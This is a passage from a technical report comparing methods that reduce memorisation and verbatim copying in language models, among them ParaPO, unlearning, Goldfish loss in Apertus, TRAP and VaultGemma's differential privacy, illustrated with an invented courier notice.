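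The second possibility has the lowest loss of all, although the paraphrase has become less likely too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to other texts that are just as good, but the probability can also move to much worse ones. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) reports that researchers widely observe methods of this kind lowering the probability of the example responses. A falling loss therefore means that copying has become less likely relative to the paraphrase, but it doesn't show what the model will write instead.

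Training a model to prefer paraphrases is unsuitable for personal details, because a paraphrase can still reveal them. If the preferred version of the parcel notice were "Send Marta Quill's deliveries to 14 Alder Row, Penwick", training would reward the model for giving out her address. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully address privacy or copyright risks, because it targets only exact wording.

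### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Training took two passes through the 16,000 pairs in batches of 64, which is only about 500 updates.

| | Before | After ParaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Copying of web passages | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| Copying of books | 15.6 | 1.6 |
| Copying in creative writing | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Recall of famous quotations | 26.5 | 1.5 |

The web and book scores are based on ROUGE-L overlap between the model's continuation and the original. The creative-writing score measures how many of the 11-grams in the model's stories, poems and speeches also occur in the Pile, so it covers ordinary requests that include no prefix.

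Copying from books fell by 90% but copying from the web fell by only about a third, even though the training pairs came from the web. The web passages were probably the harder test, because they come from the benchmark of easily extracted text that Kassem used.

In creative writing, the training mainly reduced long copies. In speeches, the 11-gram score fell from 22.3 to 13.7, but the 5-gram score hardly changed, from 97.9 to 97.5. Nearly every run of five words occurs somewhere in a large corpus, so the 5-gram score could not have fallen far. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to depart from a memorised passage only after writing much of it. If so, a detector that flags short matches would still catch the beginning of many copies.

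They also measured the model's loss on 10,000 web documents that they had not used in training. The loss barely changed for most documents, but it rose noticeably for many of those where it had been low, which the model had most likely memorised. As in Kassem's experiment, the model seems to have learned a general habit.

The same tendency explains why the model's recall of quotations collapsed. A famous line is one of the most repeated texts in any corpus, and the pairs don't distinguish it from a memorised advertisement. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge also fell. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes the loss of usefulness as slight and asks how much memorisation a useful model needs. Nobody has a good answer yet, but a model that is supposed to know the exact words of a statute needs some. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of the pairs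 with general preference data, the model kept most of its abilities and still copied noticeably less.

ParaPO is partly assessed on a "creativity index", which rises as a text shares less wording with the corpus. The index rose from 0.378 to 0.408 for stories and fell from 0.472 to 0.468 for poems. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) disputes the use of n-gram overlap to judge writing quality. In its close readings, expert writers found that language-model text with unusual word sequences often made less sense in context. The index is therefore decent evidence about copying but poor evidence about the quality of the stories.

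### Unlearning and training on random passages

Chen and colleagues compared ParaPO with two unlearning methods that target particular books. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the target text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the part of the DPO loss that concerns the rejected text, so it makes the target less likely without training the model towards a replacement. Chen and colleagues added a term to both methods to keep the model's predictions close to its original ones.

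Unlearning stopped the model from reproducing the targeted books, but it reduced copying in creative writing only from 17.3 to 16.9, a 2.3% drop compared with 25.4% for ParaPO. Unlearning therefore suits a developer that knows which texts to target, such as one that has lost a lawsuit over nine songs, while ParaPO suits one that wants its chatbot to stop borrowing from unknown bloggers.

Unlearning does not remove all similarity to memorised text. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) applied NPO to a set of stories and found that exact matches dropped to zero. The model's versions also became less similar in content and style, but did not return to the baseline. The paper concludes that unlearning reduces the legal risk without guaranteeing compliance. ParaPO has the same weakness. In a test on Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's chatbot built from Llama 3.1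 8B, ParaPO reduced the share of outputs that shared more than four events with an existing book from 2.0% to 1.2%. The share with more than two of a book's characters rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.4%.

Copying fell less when Chen and colleagues built the pairs from random web passages instead of memorised ones, possibly because the paraphrases all came from the same model and probably share its style. If the originals are ordinary web text, the model being trained can lower the loss by imitating that style, without learning anything about memorised text.

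### A system prompt that permits or forbids copying

To preserve quotations, Chen and colleagues trained another version with system prompts (instructions that a chatbot's operator places before a conversation) that either permit or forbid copying. They applied this version to Tulu 3, using general preference pairs for half of the training data.

| Copying | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3, told not to copy | Tulu 3 with ParaPO, told not to copy |
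|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages | 33.4 | 19.9 | 16.1 | 7.6 |
| Books | 15.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Creative writing | 17.3 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.3 |

Telling Tulu 3 to be original did little to reduce copying. After ParaPO training, a prompt forbidding copying reduced it by 62% on web passages and by more than a quarter in creative writing. When the prompt permitted copying, the trained model scored 27.5 on famous quotations, close to the original Tulu 3's 28.0. It also followed instructions about as well as before.

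The first two columns show the effect of ordinary instruction tuning without ParaPO. It cut book copying by more than 90% and halved copying in creative writing. It reduced copying of web passages and in creative writing more than ParaPO did on the base model, and quotation recall rose slightly, from 26.5 to 28.0. Some of this reduction may be superficial, since a chatbot treats a bare prefix differently from a model that only continues documents.

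After supervised fine-tuning alone, Tulu 3's copying in the three kinds of creative writing averaged 16.7, close to the base model's 17.3. The later stages, which train on preferences and rewards, lowered it to 8.7. Applying ParaPO directly to the fine-tuned model instead lowered it to 7.4. A developer who already trains on general preferences may therefore have most of the benefit in creative writing, and should compare ParaPO with the preference-trained model rather than the base model.

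The model has the same parameters under both system prompts, and the prompt that permits copying does not contain the words of any speech or poem. If the model can still recite a quotation under that prompt, the words must come from its parameters. Training therefore made the output depend on the prompt without removing the memory, which this report calls suppression.

For web passages and books, the evidence is less direct but supports the same conclusion. A model needs some trace of a passage to detect that it has begun to copy it. Instruction tuning probably works similarly. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) concludes that instruction tuning had hidden the memorised books in a much larger Llama model, since further training brought most of the text back.

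Suppressing quotations can satisfy OpenAI's rules but not the Munich court, where a claimant could use a switch that restores them on request as evidence that the model has memorised the passages. The operator of a hosted chatbot controls this switch through the system prompt, but anyone who downloads an open model can write their own prompt.

### Which copies should a rule penalise?

The DPO loss can train a model to quote either less or more, depending on which answers are marked as preferred. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used it to make models quote more. They sampled several answers to each question and measured what share of each answer's 25-character sequences also occurred in Wikipedia. They then paired answers of similar length and marked the one that quoted more as preferred. For Llama 2 7B, the average share rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions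 of the kind used in training, with no loss of answer quality.

They argue that readers can check a sentence copied from a trusted source far more easily than a paraphrase of it. This is a good argument when the sentence states a fact. In one of their examples, the model wrongly said before training that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six awards, in words taken from Wikipedia. ParaPO would penalise those words if the model had memorised them well enough.

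The choice of training pairs therefore determines the rule, and how well a model has memorised a passage is a bad basis for that choice. A model may have memorised a line from Shakespeare, a software licence and a novel still in copyright equally well. The cases differ in whether the work is protected, how much of it the model copies, whether the user asked for it and whether the answer says where it came from. A developer has to look up whether the work is protected, but a grader can judge the other three from the conversation once a search has identified the copied words.

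A system prompt expresses these distinctions crudely because it applies to a whole conversation. A student who asks for an essay on Churchill wants a few of Churchill's sentences quoted word for word and the rest newly written. Preference pairs could teach this more directly. For a request for a well-known line, the preferred answer would be the accurate line with its source, and the rejected answer would be a paraphrase or misquotation. For a request for an original story, the preferred answer would be newly written, and the rejected answer would reproduce a memorised passage. Chen and colleagues did not test such pairs, which would take more work to make than automatic paraphrases, but the pairs would separate acceptable from unacceptable copying roughly as OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules do.

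### Narrower training and limits on generation

Other researchers have also used replacement texts, but for named works. In *SUV*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched 500 well-known books for passages that a model reproduced, then used DPO with an invented continuation in a different genre as the preferred text. Unlike a paraphrase, such a continuation has no reason to repeat the facts of the original. To protect the model's other abilities, they removed the part of each update that opposed the direction that would preserve performance on unrelated text. In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) change the model's probabilities only at selected tokens within a memorised passage, so that it can't reproduce the exact text but should still retain the passage's meaning.

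Some evidence supports penalising only selected tokens. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compared the probability of each token under a model that had seen a text often and under one that had seen it less. The 10% of positions where the first model had the largest advantage accounted for 30% to 89% of its total advantage, depending on the model and data. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", for example, both models would give "is" a high probability, but only the first would do so for the digits. ParaPO, by contrast, lowers the probability of the whole passage, including words that any writer would have chosen.

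Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, make even smaller changes, editing at most five of a model's internal vectors for each unwanted continuation. They claim only to suppress the continuation, not to remove the information. Their test is stricter than checking a single greedy output. They generated 21 continuations from the original prefix, using several methods, and counted a failure if any one was a near-copy. By that standard, 24% of 634 passages were still recoverable after editing, compared with 32% for the closest earlier method. A developer who checked ParaPO only with top-ranked outputs could easily miss such leaks.

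Copying can also be reduced as the model writes, without changing its parameters. In *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025) take the probabilities of common grammatical words, such as "the" and "in", from a small model that has memorised very little. Changing one such word is often enough to make the larger model depart from a memorised passage, and exact copying fell about tenfold. But names and digits still come from the larger model, so this is another defence that helps novelists but does little for Marta Quill.

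*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ParaPO, blends the main model's predictions with those of a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. If the main model assigns a 98% probability to the next word of a novel and the safe model assigns it 1%, an equal blend assigns it about 41%, assuming the models agree on the relative probabilities of all other words. The software adjusts the blend at every token to keep the total departure from the safe model within a budget set by the operator. It deducts part of that budget in advance if the prompt already looks memorised.

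Across six pairs of models, this closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the main model and the safe one, and kept the text nearly as fluent and accurate as before. Unlike ParaPO, the budget comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee limits the distance from the safe model, not the number of copied words. An operator can adjust the budget without retraining. But Xu and colleagues point out that the protection such methods provide is not part of the model, so anyone who has the parameters can run the model without it.

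## Changes to the training loss in fine-tuning and in the Apertus models

Kassem's reward and ParaPO both act on a model that has already memorised its training text. A developer can also act while the model is still learning the text, by stopping training early or by changing the loss. Researchers have tested both approaches in fine-tuning, where the data are often private. The Swiss developers of the open Apertus models changed the loss throughout pretraining, on 15 trillion tokens.

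### Partial copies as an early warning

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned eight open models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. They trained on up to 5,000 examples from each dataset for up to eight epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and counted the example as memorised if greedy decoding produced the next 20 tokens exactly. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before the model had reached its best performance on unseen text or on the task.

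An exact test can't show that a model is close to memorising an example, so Slack and Al Moubayed also calculated an n-gram score, which is the percentage of the true suffix's runs of four, five and six tokens that occur in the output, in any order. A 20-token suffix has 17 + 16 + 15 = 48 such runs. Of two outputs that fail the exact test, one that gets only the first eight tokens right matches 12 runs and scores 25, while one with a single wrong token in the middle matches 33 and scores 69.

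Examples that a model memorised in the next epoch mostly had much higher scores than examples it never memorised. The gap widened with model size and was largest for news summaries and instruction-following data. The signal was less reliable in the smallest model because the scores of examples memorised in late epochs fell instead of rising.

These results compare typical scores for groups of examples, so they don't show how many false alarms a developer would get by flagging individual records. Borkar and colleagues, who predict memorisation before fine-tuning begins, came closer to testing this. In a fresh sample of one million passages, they measured what share of the memorised ones a developer would find by inspecting only the passages with the highest predicted risk.

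### Stopping at an average score of 20

Slack and Al Moubayed's rule is to stop fine-tuning when the average score over the training examples exceeds 20. They chose this threshold by trying several values, so it may need adjusting for other data or longer suffixes.

Developers more often keep the version of the model with the best perplexity on unseen text or the best task results. In these experiments, choosing by perplexity left the most memorisation, especially after training on instructions. Choosing by task results reduced memorisation but gave much worse perplexity. The n-gram rule kept memorisation low and came reasonably close to the best perplexity and the best task results.

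Its weakness is that it relies on an average. If a model has completely memorised 50 of 5,000 records and the others score 15, the average is 15.85 and training continues.

An experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues shows that an average loss can hide heavy memorisation of a few examples, although their stopping signal was the loss on unseen text rather than the training loss. They mixed 20 examples whose answer was a random four-digit number into about 2,000 ordinary ones. When they trained a model on the random-number examples alone, the loss on unseen text was lowest after one epoch, since there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept improving the average for several more epochs, which gave the model more chances to memorise the numbers. By the recommended stopping point, it had memorised them almost perfectly.

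### A penalty on phrases the model has become too sure of

Slack and Al Moubayed also added a term to the loss, so that training continues but resists memorisation:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | the tokens before xₜ) + λ Σ [max(0, p(g) − p₀(g) − τ)]²

- g is an n-gram in the training text, and the second sum covers all of them.
- p(g) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole n-gram, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
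- p₀(g) is the probability from the original model, before fine-tuning.
- τ is the rise in probability that the developer tolerates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a courier firm fine-tunes a model on its delivery notes with τ at 0.1. The original model gave "14 Alder Row, Penwick" a probability of almost zero, and the new one gives it 0.60. The penalty is (0.60 − 0.10)² = 0.25, multiplied by λ. The probability of "as soon as possible" has risen from 0.50 to 0.55, which is within the margin, so it gets no penalty. The term limits only new memorisation. If the original model had already memorised the address and given it 0.90, the address would get no penalty, because its probability could not rise by more than 0.1.

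The table averages the results for six models with 2.8 to 70 billion parameters. Goldfish loss, the third method, is explained below.

| | Examples memorised | Task performance below the best untreated result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.44% | – |
| Stopping at an average score of 20 | 8.29% | 7.80 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.05% | 5.18 points |
| Added n-gram term | 5.45% | 4.95 points |

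Slack and Al Moubayed report that the added term reduces memorisation by up to 40%. This figure is relative to their own stopping rule, against which the average reduction is 34%. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, the reduction is about 70%. The advantage over Goldfish loss is small, and Goldfish loss did better on one of the six models, Mistral 7B.

The added term requires running the original model alongside the one being trained, which takes more computing power. The original model is also an awkward baseline because it hasn't been trained on the new task. If every delivery note ends with the firm's standard closing line, the fine-tuned model should learn that line, but the penalty applies to it just as it does to Marta Quill's address.

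### TRAP compares two models trained on different records

TRAP, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues published in September 2026, deals with this problem by choosing a better reference. The developer splits the fine-tuning data at random into two halves, trains a reference model on one half in the ordinary way, and then freezes it. The model that the developer intends to release trains on the other half, with this loss for each token:

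−log p + w × max(0, log(p / p_ref) − ε)

Here p is the released model's probability for the true token, p_ref is the reference model's, w is the strength of the penalty and ε is the tolerated advantage. The courier's closing line occurs in both halves, so both models learn it and p / p_ref stays close to 1. Marta Quill's address occurs in only one half. If the released model gives "14" a probability of 30% and the reference model gives it 1%, log(p / p_ref) is 3.4, and with ε at zero the penalty is 3.4w, without anyone having to mark the address as sensitive.

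Above the threshold, the penalty multiplies the token's training signal by 1 − w. If w is 0.5, training still makes the token more likely, but half as strongly. If w is 1, the two terms cancel and training has no effect on the token until its advantage shrinks. If w is greater than 1, training makes the token less likely. If every token in a secret of L tokens stays below the threshold, the released model's probability for the whole secret is at most e^(Lε) times the reference model's. At ε = 0, the main setting in these experiments, the secret is no more likely than in a model that never saw the record. But training does not guarantee that every token stays below the threshold.

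The method treats memorisation as anything a model learns about one record that it could not have learned from the others. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this with invented job applicants, each with a "portal number" determined by six details in their file. The model learned simple rules for the numbers and had memorised almost none of them by the usual stopping point, but when the rule was too hard to learn, it memorised the applicants' numbers instead.

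In the test with 20 random numbers, TRAP brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model and raised the loss on unseen text by only a few thousandths. On student essays and clinical cases, it balanced memorisation and performance better than nearly all the alternatives. The exception was LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of added parameters and did about as well as TRAP on the essays, where combining the two worked best. Differential privacy, the subject of the next section, reached similarly low levels of memorisation only when it removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

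A model trained with TRAP learns from only half the data, although it still beat methods that used all of it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to this defence. The split also has to keep each secret in one half. If copies of the parcel notice fall in both, the reference model will memorise the address too and the penalty will disappear, so a developer should remove duplicates before splitting the data.

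### Goldfish loss leaves some tokens untrained

The n-gram term and TRAP both react to signs that a model is memorising something. Goldfish loss, introduced by Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, does not look for such signs. It leaves a fixed selection of tokens out of the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ)

Gᵢ is 0 for a token left out of the loss and 1 for any other, and N is the number of tokens that remain. The model still reads the left-out tokens as context for later ones, but training never makes them more likely there. If the model later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to predict those tokens from general patterns in language. A wrong prediction changes the context for later tokens, so the rest of the output usually differs from the original too. When Hans and colleagues left out about one token in four, 81% of outputs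 first differed from the original at a left-out token.

The program must leave out the same tokens every time the passage recurs. If it left out a random quarter of the tokens in each of eight epochs, the chance of leaving out a particular token every time would be (1/4)⁸, or about 1 in 65,000, so the model would train on nearly the whole passage. Slack and Al Moubayed describe their version of Goldfish loss as randomly sampling the tokens to leave out. If it sampled afresh in each epoch, their results in the table above understate how well the method can work.

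Leaving out every fourth token by position doesn't solve the problem either, because a news agency's article starts at a different place on each website that carries it. Hans and colleagues instead use a hash, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same apparently random number. The input is the run of tokens just before each one, so the method leaves out the same tokens wherever an article appears.

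If that run is only seven tokens long, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", because the same seven tokens always precede "Power". Hans and colleagues chose 13 tokens, since exact repeats of longer runs are rare in ordinary writing and a developer has little reason to want them memorised.

In their most severe test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss, the model memorised 84 of the articles word for word. With Goldfish loss and one token in four left out, it memorised none, though its output still shared much longer sequences with the articles than the output of a model that had never seen them. The method also wastes some training text, since a developer using this setting needs 26.7 billion tokens to calculate the loss on 20 billion.

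Goldfish loss has none of the four parts of a leakage rule set out in the first section: a named forbidden output, a detector, a similarity threshold and a penalty. Which tokens are left out of the loss depends only on the hash, so the method treats a novel, a software licence and a private letter the same way, whether or not the model is about to memorise them. One advantage is that there is no detector that could miss a copy, and nobody needs to collect secrets as examples of what the model should avoid. Training also does not push down the probability of the left-out tokens, which avoids the revealingly low probabilities that Roger warned about. The drawback is that the hash takes no account of which texts a model ought to quote accurately. Hans and colleagues point out that a developer could apply the loss only to documents from high-risk sources, but the developer would then have to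 decide which sources those are.

### How Apertus chooses the tokens

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the Apertus models in 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The project publishes its training data and code as well as the parameters. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) argue for acting against leakage during pretraining because anyone can retrain an open model, and further training can undo safeguards added at the end.

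The software chooses the tokens while it prepares the data:

1. It fills a large table, once, with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. For each token in a document, it takes the 50 tokens before it, multiplies their identification numbers together and reduces the result to a position in the table.
3. If the number at that position is below 1/50, the software marks the token.
4. During training, the program calculates the loss on all tokens except the marked ones.

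This leaves out about 2% of tokens, far fewer than the quarter or third that Hans and colleagues usually left out. On average, ten tokens are left out of a 500-token passage. Suppose the model has memorised the other 490 perfectly and predicts each of the ten correctly half the time. The chance of an exact copy is then (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the guesses are independent, but they often are not, because a model that has identified a passage's subject or style will guess better throughout. The result also depends heavily on how predictable the text is. In a standard contract, where the model might guess each missing token correctly 90% of the time, the chance of an exact copy is 35%.

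The number of untrained tokens also varies between passages, and those with only a few are much easier to copy. Allowing for this raises the average chance of copying a 500-token passage from 0.1% to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The same formula gives 61% for a passage of 50 tokens, the length used in many extraction tests, so in theory the Apertus setting protects long passages but not short ones.

### Tests with up to 128 repetitions

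To test the method, the Apertus team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the pretraining data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the finished models the beginning of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original text. The table shows the average ROUGE-L scores for 500-token prefixes. The last column comes from *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a related Swiss study that applied the same test to a smaller model trained with the ordinary loss.

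| Repetitions | Apertus 70B, greedy decoding | Apertus 70B, random sampling | 8-billion-parameter test model, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | – |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.185 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.175 | 0.191 |
| 32 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 0.710 |
| 64 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.888 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.965 |

Two unrelated passages from these books score about 0.18, so Apertus did little better on passages it had seen 128 times than on ones it had never seen. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model gave similar results, and prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens made no difference. Greedy decoding often produced repetitive text, which can lower the score even if the training method gives no protection. But random sampling produced text about as varied as the originals, and its scores were just as low.

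The longest run of tokens that the 70-billion-parameter model shared with an original averaged about six, compared with five for passages it had never seen. This is much shorter than the runs of about 50 tokens expected if the model had memorised everything except the marked tokens.

Goldfish loss probably explains only part of the difference. Apertus trained on about 180 times as much text as the test model in the last column, and Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies leaves a weaker trace when the corpus is larger. The Apertus team did not train a second model with the ordinary loss to separate the two effects.

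The better evidence for the method therefore comes from the smaller test models, which the Swiss researchers trained with and without Goldfish loss on the same 83 billion tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports that models trained with Goldfish loss at the Apertus settings scored below 0.4 even in the conditions that most favoured memorisation. The method reduced memorisation but did not eliminate it, and the remaining memorisation rose slightly with model size and repetition.

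The same experiment led to an alternative that does not change the loss. Models recalled passages best from prefixes near the start of their input, so the researchers put about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before each passage during training. Scores then stayed at about 0.18 however many times a passage was repeated, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Like Goldfish loss, this method offers no guarantee, and the researchers tested it only with greedy decoding.

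### The effect on benchmark scores

The comparison of benchmark scores also uses the smaller test models, not Apertus itself.

| Test | 3 billion, ordinary | 3 billion, Goldfish | 8 billion, ordinary | 8 billion, Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 46.1 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.7 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 38.4 | 36.5 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
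| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25.7 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 27.0 |

Leaving 2% of tokens out of the loss does little harm to performance. With Goldfish loss, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better on nearly all tests, while the 3-billion-parameter model mostly did slightly worse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that the method may even improve large models, which is a generous reading of such small and mixed differences, especially as random guessing would score 25 on MMLU.

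### Near-copies, searches and short details

After setting aside tables, lists and similar repetitive text, the team found 22 memorised passages, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more, among the 10,672 it had planted. All 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear many times elsewhere in the training data.

This happens because a single different token changes the hash. The planted passages had a line break about every 21 tokens, while websites break the same text in other places, so any run of 50 tokens contains at least one difference. The software then marks different tokens to leave out in each version, and the model learns from one version what is missing from another. With two such versions, the chance that a given token is left out of both is 1 in 2,500, so a 500-token passage most likely contains no such token.

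Reciting the Constitution does no harm, and many users would want a model to be able to do it. But Nik Khah found the same small differences between copies of famous novels, so a model could memorise a popular book still in copyright in the same way. Hans and colleagues recommend standardising spaces and similar characters before hashing, which would help with line breaks but not with a different edition or a reworded sentence.

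A determined attacker may also extract more text than the Apertus tests suggest. Hans and colleagues tried beam search, which explores many continuations at once and so can find the missing tokens by trying alternatives. With 30 continuations, it recovered little from a model trained without a third of the tokens, but it helped more when fewer tokens were left out. Apertus leaves out only one token in 50, and its tests used greedy decoding and random sampling, which are much weaker tests than beam search.

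Goldfish loss also does not hide which texts a model has trained on. Hans and colleagues set their membership tests to wrongly flag only 0.1% of unseen articles. A test based on the loss alone identified over 95% of the training articles in an ordinary model, but under 10% when Goldfish loss left out a third or a quarter of the tokens. A more sensitive test, which also uses how far ordinary software can compress each text, still identified more than 60%.

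Ustaomeroglu and colleagues included Goldfish loss in their comparison with TRAP, where it was one of a large group of methods that mostly had little effect on memorisation. The comparison measured how strongly a model retained a short secret, such as a phone number. Goldfish loss trains the model on most or all of the tokens in such a secret, so this result does not contradict the good results for long passages.

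The parcel notice about Marta Quill shows how little protection this gives to personal details. If the notice stands at the start of a document, there are not yet 50 tokens to hash, so the software leaves no tokens out of the loss. If it appears on many different pages, the text before it varies, and a token left out in one copy is included in nearly all the others. Even if the preceding text never changes, there is a 78% chance that none of 12 tokens in the address is left out. The Apertus team instead removed what personal data they could find before training began.

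The figures here describe the 2025 models. CSCS (2026) announced their successor, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026.

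## VaultGemma and training with differential privacy

Goldfish loss greatly reduced long copies in tests, but nobody can prove how much a model trained with it will leak. Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, using differential privacy, which provably limits how much any one piece of training text can change the finished model. The limit holds against every possible attack, but it weakens quickly when a text is repeated. VaultGemma is also much less capable than ordinary models of its size.

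### The definition

Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Let A be the training procedure. It makes random choices, so it can produce many different models from the same data. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition: A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

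Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0, the record makes no difference, so the model can't learn from it. At ε = 2, the record can make a result at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, and at ε = 10, at most about 22,000 times as likely. Delta (δ) is an extra probability allowed on top of that limit, and developers try to keep it negligible.

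Suppose the extra record is the parcel notice with Marta Quill's address, and O is the set of results in which the model gives her address when asked. If a model trained without the notice would produce the address once in a million attempts, a model trained with it at ε = 2 would produce it at most about 7.4 times in a million.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to meet the definition is an algorithm called DP-SGD, which changes each training step. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of examples. DP-SGD works as follows:

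1. The program draws a batch at random and calculates a separate gradient for each example.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the program shrinks it to that limit without changing its direction. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.) This is called clipping.
3. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to adjust the parameters.

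Here is an invented batch of three texts for a model with only two parameters and a clipping limit of 1.

| Text | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel notice | (3.0, 4.0) | 5.00 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Recipe | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Weather report | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.54 | (0.5, −0.2) |
| Total | (3.8, 4.2) | | (1.4, 1.0) |

The notice dominates the total before clipping, but afterwards it can move the total by a distance of at most 1. If the noise is (−0.4, −0.3), the program uses (1.0, 0.7). Without the notice, the clipped total would be (0.8, 0.2), and noise of (0.2, 0.5) would give the same result. Both noise draws are quite ordinary, so someone who sees only (1.0, 0.7) can't be sure whether the notice was in the batch.

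The noise also obscures what the developer wants the model to learn, so private training needs very large batches. In VaultGemma's training, the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit. Across a billion parameters, the noise vector is typically about 19,000 times as long as the limit. The gradients of 1,000 examples could never add up to more than 1,000 times the limit. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences, so a pattern common to many of them could stand out.

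DP-SGD, like Goldfish loss, needs no detector or list of secrets, because it treats a recipe and a private letter the same way. It also limits leakage of short details, however they are worded, which Goldfish loss does not do at the Apertus setting.

### What Google guarantees

The model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The sequence is the unit of protection, the "record" in the definition of differential privacy. The software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence may contain one page of a novel or several unrelated web posts.

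The guarantee covers the model's parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that anything people do with the model after training counts as processing the protected result and cannot weaken the guarantee. Unlike suppression, the guarantee therefore holds against longer prefixes, beam search and further training on unrelated data.

How much protection this gives depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove the tightest possible upper limit on an attacker's success, given the attacker's chance of guessing right without the record. The table applies their result to VaultGemma's ε of 2 for an attacker who gets one guess. The last column is for a secret that occurs in seven sequences.

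| Secret | Chance without the text | Limit, one sequence | Limit, seven sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 equally likely streets | 10% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| Four-digit code | 0.01% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Seven-digit telephone number | 0.00001% | 0.00007% | 12% |

These are worst cases, and real leakage is probably far lower. But the guarantee weakens quickly when a secret is repeated. If the secret is hard to guess, each additional copy multiplies the limit by another 7.4, so seven copies multiply it by about 1.2 million.

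Google deliberately sampled documents from its better sources more than once, up to seven times, so seven copies is a realistic number. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues note that, under the guarantee, repeated sequences are separate units. Most sources contributed each document fewer than three times, but a web page may also have uncounted copies elsewhere.

In the blog post announcing the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. The first claim is slightly overstated for easily guessed facts, as the 74% in the table shows. The model is useful because it can learn from repeated text; otherwise it would not know, for example, that Paris is in France.

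### One sequence is not one person

Differential privacy limits how much one training sequence can affect the model, whatever the sequence says. It therefore does not distinguish between the capital of France and an address that fifty websites have copied. VaultGemma could give out Marta Quill's address without breaking the guarantee if enough pages contained it. The same limit may stop the model from learning a harmless fact that only one obscure article mentions.

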